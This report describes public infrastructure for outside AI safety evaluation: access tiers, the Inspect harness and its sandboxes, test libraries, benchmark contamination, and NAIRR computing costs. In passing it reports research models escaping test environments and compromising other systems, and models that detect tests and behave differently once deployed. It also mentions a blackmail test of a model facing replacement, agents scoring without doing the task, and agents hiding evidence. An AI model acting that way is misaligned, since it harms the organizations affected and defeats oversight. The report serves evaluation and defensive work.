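# Shared Public Infrastructure for AI Safety Evaluation Outside Frontier Labs

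## What an outside safety evaluation requires

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, or whether its safeguards hold. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, run these tests on their own models before release. Government institutes, specialist nonprofits and universities run them too. A third-party evaluator is a person or organization that tests a model and is separate from its developer.

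Third-party evaluators need software to run the tests, computing power, access to the model, and protection for confidential material on both sides. They often do not own these things, and frontier labs hold most of them. Some could instead come from shared public infrastructure, meaning publicly funded facilities that many research groups use, much as astronomers share telescopes. How much academics and small labs need such facilities is disputed, and the answer differs for each requirement.

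### Why test from outside

A lab that reports on the safety of a product it wants to sell has a conflict of interest. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify its own work.

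Outside evaluators also need to be able to see what happens inside the labs. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their testing environments and compromised other organizations' systems. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the labs for reporting this but points out that nobody else could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

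After its first year of work, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave other, less adversarial reasons for outside testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Outside testers try attacks that the developer missed, and the developer can then repair the safeguard. Government testers add expertise in national security. The labs accept much of this. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), wrote that outside assessments may help to confirm safety claims and supplement expertise, but only "where appropriate", which leaves much to the lab's judgment.

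### Tasks and a harness

A hypothetical university team of a few biologists and a software engineer wants to know whether a new model gives dangerous help with biology. The model is closed, meaning outsiders can use it only through the developer's interface.

The team first needs tasks that help show whether someone intent on harm would get further with the model than without it. It cannot safely test this directly, so it has to use stand-ins and show that they are good ones. The AI Security Institute uses several kinds. The cheapest is a set of questions with automatic scoring. Biologists write a grading rubric, a second language model applies it to the answers, and the team checks a sample of those grades against human experts. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. An uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such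 as internet search, on a harmless but informative task. Uplift studies come closest to measuring what the team wants to know, but they are slow and hard to design. The institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

The team also needs an evaluation harness, the software that feeds tasks to the model, lets it use tools, records what it does and scores the result. A harness can distort a result without anyone noticing. For instance, if it cuts off long answers, a model that knows the full procedure will score as though it did not. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that a model may fail a task it is capable of doing because the task is ambiguous or the harness is broken.

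A low score may also mean that the team prompted the model poorly. Evaluators therefore try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation, by rewording prompts, adding tools or letting it retry. The institute tunes these methods on one set of tasks and scores the model on another, because a team that tunes on its own test will overstate what the model can do.

A university can meet this first need without the developer's help. It has or can find biologists, and good harnesses are free, including one that the institute wrote.

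### A budget

The team pays the developer of a closed model for each request it sends through an API, an interface that lets a program use a model someone else runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so the team instead pays for computers to run it on.

The number of requests matters because small samples give imprecise results. If a model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. With 50 questions it is about 14 points, so the team could easily mistake noise for a difference between two models. Each question may also need several attempts, and each attempt needs grading. Tests in which the model works through a long task with tools cost far more than single questions.

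Money alone can solve this problem, but few university teams have as much as specialist evaluators do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

### Access to the model

So far the team can manage by itself. Access is where it starts to depend on the developer.

With an ordinary account, the team has black-box access, which means it can send requests and see only the outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains why testing the public product this way can mislead. Because the developer has added guardrails, the team cannot tell whether a model that declines a question about a pathogen lacks the knowledge or was blocked by a safeguard. Limits on requests per account can also leave the team with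 too few answers for a statistically meaningful result. And the test comes after release, when any harm may already have begun.

The developer could fix much of this without revealing the model's internals. It could switch off the filters for the team, or lend them a "helpful-only" version, which only the developer can supply and which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

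Evaluators can still use an ordinary account to check whether a member of the public can get dangerous help today, which is a fair test of the safeguards. In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, likewise distinguished between evaluations that need no collaboration from developers and those that need access developers control.

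Grey-box access means seeing or changing some of the model's inner workings. Often the team can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. If the model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question three times in ten, a black-box team must ask the question dozens of times to estimate that rate, while a grey-box team can read the probability directly. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the team's own examples and sometimes brings out abilities that prompting misses.

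White-box access lets an evaluator see and change everything in the model, including its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. The case for this access has grown stronger as models have become better at telling a test from ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluation organization, argues that a model that can deceive and can spot tests could look harmless under evaluation and behave differently once deployed. Good outputs would then be weak evidence of safety, so an evaluator would want to examine the model's internals. Apollo sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning holds regardless.

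Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets white-box access to it. For closed models, researchers have proposed structured access, in which a controlled interface gives evaluators what they need without releasing the weights. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field and found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as any customer, and anything beyond black-box access was rare.

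Adequate access also includes enough time to do the evaluation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. A week is enough for a team to run tests it already has, but rarely enough to build new ones or find the cause of an odd result.

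### Secrets on both sides

The team's questions are useful only if the model hasn't been trained on them. If it has, it may have memorized the answers and its score will be too high, a problem called contamination. A developer that knew the questions could also train the model to refuse exactly those, which would make it look safer than it is. Every question the team sends through an API reaches the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to keep the questions, but the team can't easily verify that.

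Outside access also creates security risks for the developer. Its model weights are valuable to thieves, and deeper access gives outsiders more chances to leak or reconstruct what it wants to protect. Evaluators are targets too. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an API key for public models, though it believes that no sensitive information got out.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) treats protecting the evaluator's questions and the developer's weights as a single problem. A double-blind evaluation would solve it, because the developer could not see the questions and the evaluator could not see the weights. One possible way to run such a test is in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The evaluator cannot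 set this up alone for a closed model, because the developer has to put the model inside.

Open-weight models avoid the difficulty. *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI* (Strasser, 2026) notes, about research in general, that a scientist can run such a model on a local machine without sending data to the labs.

### Permission to test and publish

A biosecurity researcher who sends a model hundreds of questions about pathogens can look much like someone planning an attack, so the developer may block the questions or close the account. Stanford HAI, a university institute that examined the policies of seven AI companies, notes that companies control the accounts researchers need, and that many block requests or limit functions in ways that keep researchers from finding safety problems. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors, which are rules that protect good-faith safety research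 if the researchers follow established good practice. A developer can grant a safe harbor voluntarily and a legislature can impose one, but a university can do neither.

Evaluation teams that get more access than ordinary customers usually do so under a private contract, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. A team with only a customer account is freer to publish but has less to report.

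### What makes the result credible

If the team gets all of this and reports that the model is not dangerous, the report's credibility depends first on the team's independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. That is a sensible minimum, but an evaluator with no financial stake may still need the lab's goodwill to see the next model, which gives it a reason to be lenient about this one. Financial auditing has long had the same problem, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

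The access must also be deep enough to support the claim. A team with an ordinary account can show that the public version of a model refused its questions, but not that the model lacks the knowledge. Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce missed dangers. They also expect it to reduce false alarms, because evaluators could rerun tests and would know more about the system.

Other people should be able to repeat the test. They need a description of the harness and settings, and access to the same model after the developer has moved on to a newer one. Labs update their models often, so without stable access a second team may test a different model.

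Finally, the evaluator must be free to publish unfavorable results. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes maximum transparency the default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, replicate it. Biology evaluations are harder to publish in full, because releasing dangerous questions would help people who want to cause harm and would contaminate later tests. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the Canadian position has evaluators state their aims and methods openly but withhold hazardous material. Others can then repeat the test only if they have controlled access to the questions, which is an argument for keeping them in a trusted shared place.

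The AI Security Institute judged that the science of safety evaluation is not developed enough for even a credible outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

### The dispute over shared facilities

In May 2026 Singapore convened a scientific exchange on AI safety, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from frontier labs, government institutes and universities, produced a consensus on research priorities. They reported solid academic agreement that deeper access allows greater outside scrutiny, and that secure facilities and procedures, which would ideally permit double-blind tests, can make such access workable. They also described an "implementation gap" between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what is in use. They said the remaining work is to determine which evaluations need which level of access, and to engineer the infrastructure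 to run efficiently. They acknowledged some trade-offs between scrutiny, security and efficiency.

The case for building shared infrastructure doesn't settle whether the public should own it. Those who favor public facilities argue that the companies under test should not own infrastructure that everyone relies on. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls for public, standardized testing tools. It also calls for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the government, to publish some of its evaluations alongside its classified work.

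Others think the labs' own programs are enough. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access like that of its employees, and METR will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors the following month. No public facility offers anything comparable for a closed frontier model. But the labs choose whom to admit. Anthropic's named partners are METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and a small university team is unlikely to be next. The terms can also change. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's agreements but judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that they fell short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised in September.

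A second alternative is to study open-weight models and leave closed ones to others. The contributors in Singapore estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. That gap is small enough for researchers to develop methods on open-weight models and to learn roughly what closed models could do some months earlier. But the university team cannot use open-weight models to find out whether the safeguards on this closed model work.

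A third option is to rely on government testers, who already examine some models before release. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can keep enough specialists or match the industry's pace, and are wary of concentrating oversight in one institution. They propose that private auditors do the work under public supervision. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* also favors licensing private verifiers over simply funding the government's center, arguing that the necessary tests do not exist yet and that a competitive sector would invent them faster.

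The most serious objection to shared facilities is that they address the wrong problem. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that organizations such as METR and Apollo already have much of the expertise, but that no system requires and rewards independent evaluation. This seems largely right for access to closed models. Public money can buy the university team computing time and a well-maintained harness, and it could pay for an enclave, but the developer would still have to agree, or be required by law, to load its model into that enclave or lend out a version without safeguards.

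## Inspect: a free evaluation harness built by a government

The university team with the biology questions can get its harness for free. In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, the software it uses for many of its own tests of frontier models, as open source, so anyone may run, read and change the code. AISI now develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. Inspect gives outside evaluators good free software, but it doesn't solve their other problems.

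### Building a small test

Cybersecurity is a better first example than biology because a typical cybersecurity test uses every part of the harness. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player has to find a short string of text, the flag, hidden on a computer. The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* includes an example of such a test in about twenty lines of code.

Writing the evaluation starts with a dataset, a table in which each row has an input and a target. Here the input describes the challenge and the target is the flag. A row can also include files, which Inspect copies to the machine that the model will search.

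The solver then produces the answer. For a plain question, it only sends the question to the model and collects the reply. Finding a flag takes many steps, so the author picks a solver that runs the model as an agent, which reasons about what to try, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it submits an answer. The author also sets limits, which in one version in the documentation are three attempts and thirty messages, so a model that would have found the flag just after the thirtieth message fails.

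The tools in this test let the model run shell commands and Python programs. Because an untested model's commands could do damage, they run in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The model itself stays outside, and Inspect sends its commands into the sandbox and returns the output. The simplest sandbox is a Docker container, a lightweight package that separates a program from the rest of the computer. With UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a team can also use virtual machines, which are harder to break out of. When AISI released the toolkit, it worried mainly about agents damaging infrastructure by accident. But it was already running tests in which the model's task is to escape, and considering how to protect Inspect's own code from an attack launched inside the sandbox. The escapes that labs disclosed in 2026 suggest that this precaution is sensible.

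The scorer then compares the answer with the target. A flag is easy to score because the model passes if the exact string appears in its submission. The biology team's written answers would need a second model as grader. A beginner can easily miss that the model under test grades its own answers unless the author names another grader.

Finally, Inspect writes a log that the team can open in a browser. They can read what the model did, message by message, to see whether it failed because it lacked the skill or because its tools were broken. To test another model, the team changes one name in the command. Inspect works with more than 20 model providers, and with open-weight models on the team's own computers.

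### A library of ready-made tests

Many teams never need to write a test because Inspect Evals, a separate project, offers a library of tests that run on Inspect. By May 2026 it held more than 120 evaluations, divided into more than 200 tasks that users can run individually, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. Ten months earlier it had just over 70 evaluations.

Many of the tests in Inspect Evals measure general ability in coding, mathematics or reasoning. The safety tests include one that checks whether agents carry out malicious requests involving fraud or harassment, and another that casts a model as a company assistant facing replacement to see whether it uses blackmail. The biology team would probably start with a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It could run them on an ordinary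 laptop and would pay only for the model's answers. The notes for UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) recommend 100 gigabytes of free disk space, and most of the tests need only half a gigabyte of memory, though a few need up to 32.

Volunteers wrote many of these tests. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week cohorts in which one manager supervised five to ten engineers as they converted published benchmarks to Inspect's format. All three authors worked at Arcadia Impact, the London organization that ran the library under contract to AISI. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the library.

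AISI paid for development and maintenance in that period, and the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for volunteer coordination. In 2025 Arcadia Impact asked AISI to increase its funding from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3. AISI provided enough for 1.2, through a £53,000 contract covering September to November. Arcadia Impact then asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects, and warned that most bug fixes and code reviews might stop without the money. It named AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), METR and the research organization RAND among its users. Donors covered the gap, including Apollo Research co-founder Marius Hobbhahn, who gave $10,000 and wrote that a large funder should be providing hundreds of thousands or millions.

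Inspect has drawn on more than 240 contributors, some of whom depend on small grants. One developer with a project on Manifund spent seven months on Inspect and its companion projects, and made 56 changes that the maintainers accepted. It is odd that software two governments use to test frontier models should depend on donations this small. Because the sums are small, a public funder could fix the problem cheaply.

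### Why Apollo gave up its own harness

Apollo Research already had its own harness and had run tens of thousands of samples on it. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why abandoning it was a hard decision. Apollo would lose control over design. For example, it had prioritized type safety (automatic checks that each part of a program receives the right kind of data) in its own code, and Inspect's developers had not. New features might arrive more slowly, and converting the existing tests could take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

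Every serious evaluator was separately solving the same problems, such as how to build a secure sandbox. Apollo also found it painful to convert its tests to its partners' formats.

Apollo tried Inspect for three months before deciding to switch to it. It ran into various problems but none that it considered fundamental, and it expected AISI to build features that would have taken Apollo months. It was also impressed with the developers, who often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo was confident that they would maintain the software for at least a few years, so its decision depended on AISI's well-staffed team as much as on the code.

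METR built an open-source cloud platform on Inspect, and AISI helped CAISI adopt the sandboxing tools. Anthropic has handed Petri, its tool for testing models for tendencies such as deception, to Meridian Labs so that people will see Petri's results as neutral.

UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* announced a five-layer guide to the harness and the infrastructure around it, with links to the code where AISI has released it. The first two layers, Evaluate and Isolate, cover the harness and the sandboxes. Connect describes a gateway between researchers and the companies that supply models, which records calls and controls spending. Run covers the machine, data and computing that a researcher uses each day. Scale explains how to run the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. AISI hopes the guide will keep other organizations from having to start from scratch, and it probably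 will save them months of mistakes, but a small team would still need access to a supercomputer to apply the fifth layer.

### How far shared software goes

A common harness makes results easier to compare, and the benefit can be large. Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions, and one gets 60% right and the other 54%. A team that knows only these totals has to treat them as independent measurements. The standard error of the gap is then √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on the 6-point gap is 1.96 times that, or nearly 10 points, so the gap could easily be noise.

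If the team has both logs, it can subtract the scores question by question. If the models disagree on only 20 of the 200 questions and the better model is right on 16 of those, the gap is still 6 points. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 200 differences divided by √200, or about 2.2 points. The margin shrinks to 4.3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be noise. Abbas and colleagues recommend this paired method and criticize leaderboards that rank models by average score alone.

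Even so, two teams using the same software can measure different things. UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of tests that run on Inspect, lists the computer science benchmark Frontier-CS twice, once with 238 problems and once with 172. Prompting also affects results. Abbas and colleagues chose to run models without special prompting or added tools, so that no model would benefit from tuning the others lacked. That is reasonable for a ranking, but a safety evaluator usually needs the elicitation they left out.

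Free software also doesn't improve access to closed models. If the developer's filters block the biology team's questions, a better harness will still record only refusals.

### When the questions leak

The library's questions are public, like its code, so anyone can download the 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge. Programs that gather web text to train new models can download them too.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of such leaks in 31 open models. They used two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH, each with a training part that developers may use and a test part that they should not. A model that has memorized a problem predicts its exact wording better than it predicts a paraphrase, so the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase each set three times. They then measured how often a model predicted a problem's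 next five tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly.

In their worked example, a model did this 38.5% of the time on the original training problems and 21.5% on the paraphrases, a relative drop of 44%. They compared this drop with the drop on the test problems, because any effect of the paraphrasing itself should be the same for both. About half of the models seemed to have trained on the training problems, which is allowed but makes comparisons unfair if the developer doesn't disclose it.

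They had less evidence about test questions. Qwen-1.8B, a small Chinese model, correctly completed every fragment they sampled from 223 GSM8K training problems and 67 MATH training problems, but from only 25 of the 5,000 MATH test problems. The method also fails to detect contamination if a model has seen both parts equally often, because the two drops cancel.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect directly by training small models from scratch on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. The models had 34 million to 344 million weights. With 10 copies or fewer, they scored about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped. But scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, because the models had memorized solutions rather than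 learned mathematics they could use on new problems.

A leak can be detectable in a model's predictions well before it changes the score. The researchers fitted a standard curve to the models' prediction error on the test, L = E + C₀·C^(−α), where C is the computing power used in training and E is the error that remains however much computing power a developer adds. For clean text, E was 3.594. With one copy of the test in the training data, nearly all the models had a lower error than that, and with 316 copies E fell to 0.035.

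The threshold of 100 copies cannot be assumed to hold for frontier models, which are vastly larger. Larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies, so a frontier model might need fewer. But additional training on fresh text diluted the effect, and developers often train for much longer than the basic runs here did. The ways to check for contamination seem likely to carry over. An evaluator can change the questions and see whether the score drops, or raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones.

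Changing the questions is easy in mathematics, where new numbers make a new problem. It's harder in biology, because an expert may have to work out the answer again if the team alters one detail of a question about a pathogen.

Another option is to use questions that nobody has seen before. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, does this by having visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that the site let a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Scores are noisy, so the best of several will be too high on average. In a simulation, picking the best of 10 versions added about 100 points to the top score. The researchers then entered several versions on the real site and found that picking the best can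 raise the score even when the underlying models are identical. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that models can overfit to the topics and formats that visitors favor. For safety testing, selective publication matters more than overfitting, because secret or fresh questions give little protection if the developer decides which results the public sees.

### Keeping the questions secret

MLCommons is a nonprofit best known for benchmarks of computing speed. Its AILuminate benchmark, described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a chatbot resists requests for harmful content in 12 categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and defamation. MLCommons publishes some prompts for developers to practice on and keeps the rest hidden for the test itself. A group of models trained for the purpose judges each response, and people check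 a small share of those judgments. The chatbot then gets a grade from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each category.

This makes it much harder for a developer to train on the exact prompts that count. But the developer of a closed model still receives the hidden prompts if MLCommons sends them through an API. One trial has used AILuminate to test whether a secure enclave could prevent this.

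Secrecy also prevents outsiders from searching the hidden prompts for mistakes, so they have to trust whoever keeps them. MLCommons has a board that balances academia with large and small companies, and a working group open to anyone made the main design decisions. The contributors included staff of Google and Meta, which sell or release the kind of system that AILuminate grades. That is normal for an industry standard, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities should be more independent.

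AILuminate also measures something narrower than what the biology team is asking about. Version 1.0 tests exchanges of one prompt and one response, in American English. A good grade indicates that a chatbot tends to refuse, but not what the model could do over a long task with tools, which the capture-the-flag test measures.

Inspect's open library and private test sets would work well together, but nobody has set up a standard way to combine them. Each owner of a private test set has its own rules for access, and Abbas and colleagues found it difficult to get results on those sets for Inspect Evals. Abbas and colleagues want one trusted procedure for storing and using private tests. A public institution would be a natural host because the job requires security, steady funding and independence from the labs, none of which a volunteer project can easily promise.

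### One harness, one set of errors

A bug in shared evaluation software affects everyone who uses it. Schaeffer and colleagues accidentally found one in another widely used harness, EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness. When they gave its scorer the correct solutions that come with the MATH benchmark, it marked only about 70% of them as right. They worked with the developers to fix the scorer and warned that MATH scores it produced before August 23, 2025 may be wrong. In a test of dangerous capabilities, marking correct answers as wrong would make a model look safer than it is.

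Abbas and colleagues warn that their own library could create "evaluation monocultures" that overlook important abilities, and could spread errors through the research community. An AISI researcher told Arcadia Impact that CAISI had already based its version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, on the one in Inspect Evals. If AISI and CAISI get the same result on Cybench, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both versions could contain the same bug.

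Users had noticed problems by September 2025, when six AISI staff and two CAISI staff sent Arcadia Impact detailed feedback. Some tests crashed. Others failed silently, for example because a tool was misconfigured or a model had found a way to score points without doing the task. Updates to software the tests depended on could also change how the tests worked without anyone noticing. Because users did not fully trust the tests, they ran their own checks, repeating some of the work that a shared library was meant to spare them.

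The maintainers checked what they accepted. Contributors worked in pairs and tested each other's code. They read logs to confirm that a frontier model or a person could complete the tasks. They also ran leading models on part of each test and investigated any score that differed from the published one by more than 5%. Differences were fairly common, because benchmark authors often leave out details such as the temperature setting. To save money, contributors often ran only 10% to 20% of the questions or stopped after spending $100. The maintainers admit this could miss rare but important cases.

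This became too much work as the library grew. On May 8, 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests and opened a register instead. Authors now keep each test in their own public repository, and the register points to one exact version of it, which should make results easier to reproduce. Before listing a test, Inspect Evals has Anthropic's Claude check that the code looks runnable, matches its description and contains nothing malicious. Tests no longer have to meet the maintainers' fuller standards for validity and scoring to be listed. The maintainers plan to show how well each test meets those standards so that users can decide for themselves. For a specialist evaluator, this is probably worth it for the larger choice of tests, but the biology team may find it harder to tell a sound test from a broken one.

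A common harness still seems better than many private ones. Schaeffer and colleagues could help repair the MATH scorer because its code was open, and the repair helped everyone who used the scorer. The same fault in a private harness might have remained for years. Evaluators can reduce the remaining risk by repeating important results with software that someone else wrote. UK AISI already lists two versions of some benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. But both versions run on Inspect, so a fault in Inspect could affect both.

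## NAIRR: shared national computing for researchers

A team that uses a free harness still has to pay to run the model. The main US public program that can help is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, data and models. It serves AI research of every kind, so safety evaluators compete for it with researchers who study cancer or crops.

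### From pilot to operations center

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds academic research, leads NAIRR. It co-chaired the task force that planned the program between 2021 and 2023 and launched a two-year pilot in January 2024.

NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot* describes an initial call for proposals that emphasized "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and gave other subjects lower priority. The first 35 projects ranged from language model safety to identifying agricultural pests, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. The next call was broader, and Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists AI safety, reliability, security and privacy together as one of five subject areas, which also include health and manufacturing.

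The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, but NSF kept it going. In September 2026 NSF announced a lasting operations center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, according to Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, the San Diego center's own announcement. A year earlier, Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* had reported a plan to spend five times as much, $35 million a year. The award can pay for staff, a national web portal, training and user support. The center will mostly coordinate computers that belong to universities, government laboratories and companies.

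NSF counts more than 800 research projects since 2024, and Bruch counts about 900 research teams and educators. Neither breaks the total down by subject, so it is unclear how many projects tested a model's safety. NSF could easily publish that number, and without it nobody can say how much NAIRR has helped outside evaluators.

### What a team can borrow

Companies supply much of what NAIRR lends. The pilot commitments listed by NSF include $24 million of computing from the chipmaker NVIDIA and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. The most useful commitment for a safety evaluator is OpenAI's pledge of up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Anthropic offered ten researchers API access to Claude, but only for work on climate change, so the biology team couldn't use it to test Claude for biological risks.

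The team could apply if it worked at a US university, nonprofit or government body, or at a startup or small business with a federal grant. It would write up to three pages and justify the computing it requested. For the first call, NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* told applicants that reviewers would consider the project's fit with the theme, its readiness, its technical feasibility, its need for advanced computing, and whether the team had the experience to use it. Those first projects were meant to finish within six months, while later awards last twelve.

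Reviewers consider proposals monthly. A team that applies by the 15th gets a decision by the end of that month, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, or by the end of the following month, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. That is quick for a research grant, but evaluators may have a week to test a model before its release, so a team would need to hold an allocation already.

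NAIRR sets no upper limit on requests for computing, but it doesn't pay for the research itself. The team would need other funding for its engineer's salary, the biologists who write and grade questions, and the participants in any uplift study.

### What an evaluation costs

A team can estimate its bill for running a model with one multiplication:

cost = tasks × models × repeats × price per run

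A run here is one attempt by one model at one task. The best public prices for runs come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton project that tested nine models on nine sets of agent tasks, including coding, web browsing and customer service, and recorded what each run cost.

The biology team doesn't need a national program to run multiple-choice tests, because they are cheap. If each of the 3,668 questions on hazardous knowledge takes 300 tokens to ask and 1,000 to answer, one pass at September 2025 prices would have cost about $38 with OpenAI's GPT-5 ($1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens) and about $290 with Claude Opus 4.1 ($15 and $75).

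Agents cost much more because every step is another request, and a task can take dozens of steps. Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used the project's data and found that one coding task cost as little as 8 cents with DeepSeek R1 and as much as $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 set to reason at length. Kapoor and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing test because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.

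More recent prices are lower, at least for coding. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026, running all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost $715 with Claude 5, $760 with GPT-5.5 and $935 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is $1.43 to $1.87 a run, compared with a median of $3.26 on the 50 tasks from the same benchmark that the Princeton project used. The comparison is rough because the agent software differed.

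Running three models ten times on each of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench would cost $2,400 at $2 a run (40 × 3 × 10 × $2) and $38,400 at $32 a run. Hacking may well take more steps than fixing a bug, so the true figure could be anywhere in between. Elicitation adds to the cost, since a team that tries five combinations of prompts and tools on every challenge pays five times as much.

Ten repeats may be too few for a safety test. If a model finds a dangerous solution in one of every 20 attempts on average, a team that makes ten attempts will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The team needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the solution, which raises the cost of the $2,400 study to about $14,000.

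Measuring reliability also requires repeated runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a customer-service test on which an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. Repeating the whole Princeton study eight times would cost about $320,000. The article argues that academics, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits. This seems right for broad comparisons of many models, but a university team can often afford to study one narrow question.

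### Cheaper tests

Researchers have found ways to cut these costs, but these methods suit leaderboards better than safety tests. Ndzomga proposes running a new agent only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to distinguish them. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and mostly preserves the ranking, but it predicts actual scores much less well. Ndzomga tried several ways of choosing a smaller set of tasks, and the best one explained 90% of the variation in scores, but only 65% once the agents ran on unfamiliar software.

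A safety evaluator usually cares about the score itself, especially on the hardest tasks. If no earlier model could complete a step in making a weapon, the filter would drop that task, and the evaluator would miss the first model that could complete it.

Shi and colleagues save money within each task by stopping runs early. They trained a program on earlier agents' runs to predict whether a new run will succeed, and they stop the run once the program's confidence is high enough. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 26% of the steps and changed each agent's score by about one percentage point. But the program could stop a new model too soon if the model was solving the task in a way earlier agents never did. Evaluators also have to let an agent keep running if they want to know what it does after finishing its task, such as whether it hides evidence of what it did.

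Sharing results has fewer drawbacks. Hugging Face points out that labs, academics and auditors pay separately for nearly the same runs, then publish a single accuracy figure that nobody else can build on. If they published full logs in a common format, the next team could spend its budget on new tests. The costs in those logs also need to be calculated consistently, because inconsistent accounting distorts comparisons between agents. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the costs of 58,197 records from the Princeton project with one standard method for this reason. NAIRR's new portal would be a sensible place to host such logs, with restricted access to the hazardous ones.

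### What a grant leaves out

Whether NAIRR can help depends more on the kind of model than on the size of the bill.

| Evaluation | What NAIRR can lend | What the team still needs |
|---|---|---|
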